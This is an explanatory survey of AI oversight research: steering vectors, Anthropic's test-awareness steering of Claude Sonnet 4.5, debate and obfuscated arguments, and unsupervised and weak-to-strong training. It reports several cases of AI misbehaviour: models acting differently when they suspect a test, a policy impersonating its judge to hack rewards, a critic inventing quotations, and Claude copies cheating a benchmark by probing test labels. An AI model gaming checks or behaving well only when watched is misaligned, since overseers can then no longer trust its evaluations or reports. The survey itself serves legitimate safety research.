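One early success was the result of a labelling error. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise that a proposed answer is made up. On one part of it, a vector trained on TruthfulQA had raised the score from 25% to 56%, which suggested that the vector made the model more truthful in general. The team later found that the correct answer to every question had been reversed. If each question had two options, steering had actually lowered the model's accuracy from 75% to 44%. The original 25% score was a clue, since guessing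 would give about 50% on such questions. After the team fixed the labels, the vectors at best left performance on HaluEval unchanged.

The team also came to think that the multiple-choice versions of both TruthfulQA and HaluEval were poor datasets. The vector may have led the model to exploit simple patterns in TruthfulQA's answers instead of making it more truthful. The early gain from a single question is consistent with this, because a model can learn almost nothing about the facts in the other questions from one question. A vector that made the model more careful in general could also explain the gain, but it should have improved results on HaluEval too.

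Google DeepMind listed several checks it should have made. Reading a representative sample of every dataset and its labels would have exposed the reversed answers and the weak questions. Testing longer answers sooner would have revealed some of the negative results earlier. Automated tests of the team's software would have caught faults that took up several days of engineering time and partly compromised the results. With only 256 questions in the validation set, the team could clearly detect only improvements of about 10 points or more, so it could not build on smaller ones. It also had not saved complete results for many-example prompting on the first version, which turned out to be one of the most important comparisons.

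The bidirectional part of the method proved unnecessary too. An ordinary preference loss worked about as well, and the team recommended using that instead.

Alex Turner, who wrote up the project with Mark Kurzeja, announced the result on the Alignment Forum. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic of the approach, had predicted the outcome better than Turner himself had. In a comment, Turner recalled that the most painful part was losing a bet. He still thought steering had targeted uses, and the team remained enthusiastic about conditional steering.

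Outside researchers have continued to use BiDPO for purposes that the Gemini result does not rule out. For example, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make Llama models seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The steering factor is convenient for this because researchers can increase it gradually. The method may work less well for drastic changes. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that this is because BiDPO requires equal and opposite effects.

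### Anthropic's test of 29 latents

Anthropic took its vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Anthropic had already shown that turning up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reports a more systematic test on the same model. The researchers chose 29 latents, out of millions, that seemed to relate to social bias or political ideology. They steered with one latent at a time and measured the effects on tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

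The researchers tried steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's MMLU score. Outside that range the score fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable, so they looked for useful effects between −5 and 5.

Many latents affected the behaviour their labels suggested. Steering with a latent labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from the bottom to the top of the range raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and doing the same with a latent for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points.

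However, the same anti-abortion latent also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. A latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A developer who had read only the label might have expected it to reduce bias.

Anthropic's explanation was that it had labelled each latent by the text that activates it. A latent that responds to discussions of gender bias need not reduce bias when someone adds its direction to the activations, and its label doesn't indicate whether bias will rise or fall. Overlapping directions, as in the fermentation example, could explain some of the side effects. Anthropic itself suggested that the concepts might be correlated within the model.

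The most encouraging results came from two latents, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard benchmark. Turning up the second by a factor of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy held steady. The neutrality latent may have reduced accuracy slightly. Because bias scores improved in all nine categories, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance from picking the best of 29 latents. But all the tests were multiple-choice, so they do not show how the steered model would behave in conversation.

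Anthropic called these findings mixed and concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. This label is more favourable than Google DeepMind's partly because the two developers judged success differently. Google DeepMind ended its project because BiDPO, which raised accuracy by 17.6 points, did not beat prompting or LoRA. Anthropic mainly tested whether steering had the intended effects and what else it changed. In a preliminary comparison on the questions about abortion and immigration, it found that prompts were about as effective and specific as latents. If that comparison had been the main test, as it was at Google DeepMind, the study would have looked closer to a negative result. Anthropic listed the comparison with prompting among the topics for future work and cautioned that its experiments were limited.

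### AxBench

Researchers at Stanford and a second group made the comparison with prompting on a much larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's latents and tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

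$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. A steered answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but no longer makes sense therefore scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. The table shows averages over both models.

| Method | Steering score | Win rate against SAE steering | AUROC for detecting the concept |
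|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the paper | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.165 | – | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

Prompting beat SAE steering by a wide margin, and the margin grew with model size. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while SAE steering scored around 0.16 on both. Google DeepMind had seen a similar pattern on Gemini, where better models made better use of their prompts and steering did not improve as much.

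The last column supports Anthropic's point about labels. A linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but steering with it was among the least effective ways to make the model produce that concept. Choosing latents with labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the low SAE scores, and two later papers followed this up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most latents either respond clearly to a concept in the input or influence the output, and few do both. Keeping only latents with a strong influence on the output nearly tripled SAE steering's score on AxBench. At one layer, it was the best of the methods that work on activations. This is good evidence that the original test understated what SAEs can do.

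Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still did better than steering when both used the same concepts, which is a fairer comparison.

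Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage and think it is more useful for research than in products. So for most practical purposes, Google DeepMind was right to stop when BiDPO failed to beat a prompt. Steering is more promising when a prompt cannot easily produce the change researchers need.

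### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran the model through invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model behaved well in all 100 scenarios of one set, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. More realistic scenarios would address this, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers them very hard to build, partly because a model can recognise text that another model wrote.

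Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to suppress the model's test awareness with steering. They first used an SAE to compare the finished model with an earlier snapshot from its training. Latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on the test scenarios had increased most. The researchers selected ten latents that might be related to test awareness, including four from this comparison.

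They also made four vectors from contrasting prompts. For one, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn.

| Set of scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
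|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, all 14 vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Ten random SAE directions of the same length reduced it less and never led to a misaligned action, so disturbing the model alone did not explain the effect. Even with the most effective vector, the misalignment rate stayed below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was roughly 11%. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests accounted for part of the model's good behaviour, and that the model had also genuinely improved.

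The experiment measured what the model wrote and did, which is only indirect evidence of whether it recognised a test. A vector might combine test awareness with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically, and removing that tendency could itself cause misbehaviour. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activated the latents was about good or bad conduct. Steering may also have made the model reason less carefully in some cases.

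According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, SAEs failed to beat a simple steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When it was working on SAEs in 2024, the team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like test awareness.

The data show no clear advantage for SAE directions, but they are too limited to rank the two kinds of vector precisely. In a set of 100 scenarios, a difference of three percentage points is only three responses. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and it scaled all the SAE directions to the same length but did not do this for the contrastive vectors. In a separate test with longer conversations, one vector of each kind increased several types of concerning behaviour. The SAE had been useful earlier, when it showed that the model's representations of fake and fictional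 content had grown stronger during training.

Anthropic repeated the approach on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Tim Hua, an outside researcher who works on similar steering experiments, steering again made the model mention tests less often, but this time it had little effect on how often the model misbehaved. He tentatively suggested that Anthropic had changed its training so that the model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Another commenter warned that steering could stop a model from mentioning its suspicions even though those suspicions still influenced its behavior.

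## Debate between AI systems as a method of supervision

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. The method needs only what the systems write, unlike probes, SAEs and steering vectors, which need access to a model's activations. In December 2020, researchers at OpenAI disclosed an obstacle to debate that they could not remove. Google DeepMind published its most encouraging result on the method in August 2026.

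### The proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having an AI system debate against itself to train it on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that practice at winning debates would make a system more honest.

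An honest debater's main advantage is that it can choose which part of the opponent's argument to attack. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers in *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's early experiments. There are eight primes up to 20, but a dishonest debater claims nine. It has to say where they are, so it claims five up to 10 and four above 10. The honest debater disputes the count up to 10. The dishonest one then claims three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, and the honest one disputes the second count. A judge who could not have counted the primes up to 20 has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime.

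Each round halves the part in dispute, so 20 rounds could narrow a million-step argument to a single step. Irving and colleagues compared this to a result in complexity theory. With perfect play, debate could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, the class of questions a judge can settle by checking a single written proof. But perfect play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which half contains the error.

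### OpenAI's debates between people

In the second half of 2019, the OpenAI team tested debate with people in all the roles. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It also decided in advance what would count as a negative result, such as a dishonest strategy that reliably won on some question.

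Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team added a new rule in response to each dishonest tactic.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering attention away from weak points | Each round has to focus on one disputed claim from the round before |
| Using vague words and choosing their meaning later | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
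| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question endlessly | Debaters pay part of their score to choose what comes next |

The claim about two primes between 5 and 10 shows why the team needed cross-examination. The claim is false if "between" excludes 5, and if it includes 5, the claim is true but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. A debater who never says which meaning it intended can escape both objections. Under the new rule, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

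These rules help an honest debater who knows where the error is but can't get the judge to look at it, but they help much less when the debater can't find the error.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest one, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

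In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with exactly one wrong step, and neither debater knows which it is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks one step at random will find the flaw 1% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute each time. Six or seven guesses narrow the argument to a single step, but the chance that it is the wrong one is still only 1%.

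The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument with 100 steps probably contains a mistake. If the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, and then checks a random step and finds it correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. The judge could settle the matter by checking every step, but only if the argument is fairly short. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, a computation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in a form that people can check.

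Obfuscated arguments are also easy to build. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater doesn't need to know which. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four, and after seven rounds in total there are 128, only one of which is wrong.

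Barnes and Christiano wrote that they "don't have a fix". As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. Barnes and Christiano newly found that people could often create the problem in ordinary language, and that a judge would struggle to distinguish the result from honest argument. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they had no experiments with AI debaters. They described the problem as a possibly important limit on the size of the arguments that debate can verify.

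They disclosed an obstacle in their post but did not announce that OpenAI was giving up on debate. However, they thought theoretical work or machine learning experiments would probably be a better way to study the problem than more debates between people.

### Anthropic's 2023 update

Anthropic reported mixed but mostly encouraging results three years later. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described experiments in which versions of Claude 2 argued about a passage hidden from the judge, which was another version of the model. The judge had to rely on the debaters' arguments and on quotations that software had checked against the passage. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had not been coherent enough to debate over several rounds. The new debaters therefore wrote one argument each, without seeing the other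 side's.

The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, which was disappointing because debate is supposed to keep working as AI systems improve. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities probably explained this result, and concluded that the method "shows promise" in a simple setting.

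Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, wrote that this earlier work had failed to show a significant increase in judges' accuracy from training models to debate, and reported that their own training did produce one. Their criticism is compatible with the earlier work's 4.6-point gain, which came from comparing the judge at different stages of its own training and so is weak evidence about whether training the debaters helped.

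### Google DeepMind's test without hidden texts

Anthropic's judge needed help mainly because the researchers had hidden the passage from it. People who supervise very capable AI systems will probably also be worse at reasoning than those systems, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

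The researchers used nine sets of 128 questions, each with two possible answers. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B). The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with "consultancy", in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time.

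| Tasks | Debate compared with one adviser | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Three reading tasks with the text hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for Gemma 7B |
| Five tasks without a hidden text, including mathematics and logic | Better | Mixed |
| One task with images | Better | No significant difference |

On the five tasks in the middle row, debate made GPT-3.5 significantly more accurate and had no significant effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debates than without them. The researchers gave most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two judges of middling ability, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded that debate had little or no benefit on these tasks, which is the negative result the team mentioned in its 2024 summary.

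Even on the reading tasks, the judges did best when they read the text themselves. Debate's wins over the single adviser are also less impressive because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that with newer models, debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

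Kenton and Siegel's team also analysed cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer that the model would have chosen. Judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they caught wrong answers much more often but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. These effects can cancel out. On the five tasks without a hidden text, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a loss of 4 points on those questions would offset a gain of 21 points on the rest. For training, however, catching errors may matter more than overall accuracy, because a judge that rewards a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

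The researchers called their results weakly promising. Judges did not become more accurate when debates had more rounds, or when the most persuasive of four arguments was picked to imitate the effect of training. The researchers did not train any models to debate in these experiments, although training was the purpose of the original proposal.

### Training with debate

The Google DeepMind group ran the missing experiment and published it in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model played both "Alice", who solved a problem, and "Bob", who criticised the solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

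In the baseline, Alice trained without a critic and soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse, which is known as *reward hacking*. With Bob as a critic, her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and Janzer's team considered the stability more important than the extra two points. On real tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

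The paper also reports several negative results. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also stop Bob from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. When they deliberately weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations, although letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Showing the judge two solutions at once and making Alice number her steps did worse than the baseline, and early versions that allowed draws did no better than it. Anthropic had hoped that undecided debates would reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, though its proposed set-up was different.

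The goal has also changed since 2018. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt or innocence. Bob can be allowed to lie because the developers would use only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Debate can therefore be useful even if it doesn't make both sides honest, as long as Alice's answers improve.

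### The obstacle since 2020

The August 2026 results don't show that debate can overcome obfuscated arguments. The experiment used competition problems, which usually have fairly short solutions, so it did not test long arguments whose flaws neither side could find. Kenton and Janzer's team acknowledge that debate may also work differently on tasks where no answer is clearly correct.

Theorists have tried to remove the obstacle with new rules. In *prover–estimator debate*, a protocol from June 2025, one system breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true, so the second system no longer has to identify the false part. The protocol gives honest debaters a workable winning strategy under certain assumptions, including that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with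 this protocol and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. So there is a partial theoretical answer to the problem Barnes and Christiano disclosed, but still little evidence that it works in practice.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three developers that clearly still works on debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the team plans to continue, focusing on tasks that are hard to grade and on stopping critics from exploiting the judge. OpenAI's last detailed progress report on debate seems to be from December 2020, and Anthropic's from November 2023. Neither company appears to have announced that it stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether they dropped debate, continued it privately or moved on to related methods.

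## Training strong models with weak labels or none

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. Other methods assume that the judge will often be wrong, or that there will be none. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If developers trained the assistant on people's mistaken labels, it might learn to predict what people would say instead of giving its own best answer.

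One way around this is to look for what the model knows in its activations, without using labels. Another is to train the model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope it does better than the supervisor. In December 2023, Google DeepMind published a negative result on the first approach and OpenAI published mixed results on the second. Anthropic has since worked on both, and in April 2026 it disclosed that a method from a very successful experiment on small models made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

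### Contrast-consistent search

Training a linear probe for truth normally requires statements labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one.

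CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale the results. They then train a probe that gives each text a value $p$ between 0 and 1. For a question with the texts $x^+$ and $x^-$, the loss is

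$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two values add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

| Value for "Yes" | Value for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

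The top two rows have the same loss although their answers are opposite. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it can't determine which group should get the answer "yes". Researchers choose the assignment that matches more known answers.

The early results were good. CCS did better than simply asking the model on a varied collection of ten datasets.

### Google DeepMind's proofs

Burns and his colleagues had argued that few things represented in a language model besides its knowledge would satisfy this condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it.

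A probe can reach a loss of zero, the lowest possible, by detecting only whether a question mentions cats. Such a probe would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question mentions cats, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero because the two values always add up to one and the probe is always certain. But it would answer "Yes" when asked whether cats are reptiles and "No" when asked whether dogs are mammals.

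A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and any list of answers, however wrong. On every question where the probe disagrees with the list, replace each value $p$ with $1 - p$. The new probe gives exactly the answers on the list, and its loss is the same as before. (This requires a small correction to the loss, which otherwise favours low values.)

The proofs show that bad probes with a perfect score exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could represent it. What training finds depends on which patterns stand out in the activations, and truth might be the most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what the method found in practice.

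### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Most of the experiments used Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the multiple-choice study. The simplest used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS classified the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when they were added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts with 100% accuracy.

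Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that no real dataset would look like this, so they tried a more natural distraction. They inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

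In a subtler test, the prompt showed how Alice had labeled the topics of other texts, but not her opinion on the one being classified. Her labels were correct except for texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels stayed accurate in this test, so the result is weaker evidence against unsupervised methods in general.

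One experiment, with no planted distraction, tested CCS on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. CCS did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. If the probe were detecting the model's knowledge, this wording should not matter. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other models.

An ordinary probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the information. The consistency condition seemed to contribute little. The researchers compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and does not use the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. An earlier analysis had found PCA to be about 97% as effective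 as CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that existing unsupervised methods were insufficient for discovering what a model knows. They expected better consistency conditions to fail similarly, because a language model trained on the internet benefits from representing what various people believe, such as supporters of a political party. Those beliefs are roughly consistent too. This prediction is plausible, but the experiments with Alice support it less directly than they seem to. As the researchers point out, the probes may have tracked something cruder than her beliefs, such as whether the word "positive" appeared twice in the prompt.

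### Later methods without labels

One repair proposed by other researchers, Cluster-Norm, groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that a distraction such as "Banana" stands out less. In June 2025, Anthropic published a different kind of algorithm, which searches for logically consistent true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct ones when the training sets were small.

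In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results would hold on less convenient data. The group, which included Anthropic researchers, compared CCS, PCA and several prompting methods. It also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which researchers train a probe on easy questions with reliable labels and apply it to hard ones. The easy questions here were about which of two numbers was larger.

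Distractions still caused errors. On school mathematics problems, a character's agreement with one of two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians and other public figures, the outputs of nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt was about the facts.

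Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods to detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, which is probably closer to real use. Only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. When the data mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, the methods' predictions were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics.

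Combining several methods helped only in some cases. The group did not test fine-tuning on labels from Anthropic's 2025 algorithm. It used a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, so the algorithm might do somewhat better. But the 2023 criticism has held up well across newer methods and more realistic data. These methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, so a failure there may go unnoticed.

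### Learning from a weaker teacher

Collin Burns had moved to OpenAI by the time Google DeepMind published its criticism, and was the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which appeared the same month. The paper uses a small language model in place of a human supervisor and a larger one in place of a superhuman AI. The researchers train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They train the larger model, the student, on these labels. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and treat its performance as the ceiling.

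The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 65% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure is sensitive to noise when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. An error of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points.

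A student might outperform its teacher because it already learned the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But a capable student could also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited training data it should reproduce them perfectly.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Best improvement |
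|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Higher when the researchers trained a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Up 0.1 to 0.2 after extra training on the conversations |

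The large improvement on the language datasets came from adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With this term, the student copied the teacher's mistakes less often.

The preference task matters most for safety because developers use such predictions to build *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on this task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment, together with the extra training, would have raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from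 theory that the strong model should not train for too long on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues found the results highly encouraging overall, but wrote that "none of our methods work consistently in all settings". They thought ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The experiments may also have been easier than supervising superhuman models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, whereas the students in these experiments had no particular training in imitating small language models. The students' training data also probably included many correct human answers to similar questions from the internet, and there may be no such examples of superhuman work.

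### Nine copies of Claude

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the OpenAI paper, returned to the problem at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude do the research. The team chose the kind of task on which OpenAI's results had been weakest, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher and student were small open Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

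Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their results and code on a forum. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. The copies reached a PGR of 0.97 after a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

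One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS. Claude trained a CCS probe on the student's activations and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agreed. Claude also used the teacher's labels to determine which side of the probe's direction counted as "better". This is compatible with Google DeepMind's criticism, because a signal too unreliable to identify the truth alone can still help filter out another source's mistakes.

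The comparison with 0.23 is uneven because the two people adapted existing methods, while the copies of Claude could invent new ones and had far more working time. The copies could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly guided their search. Some exploited this by trying many random starting values and keeping whichever happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic wrote that it had detected and disqualified cheating entries, but even legitimate methods can overfit to a test that researchers consult hundreds of times.

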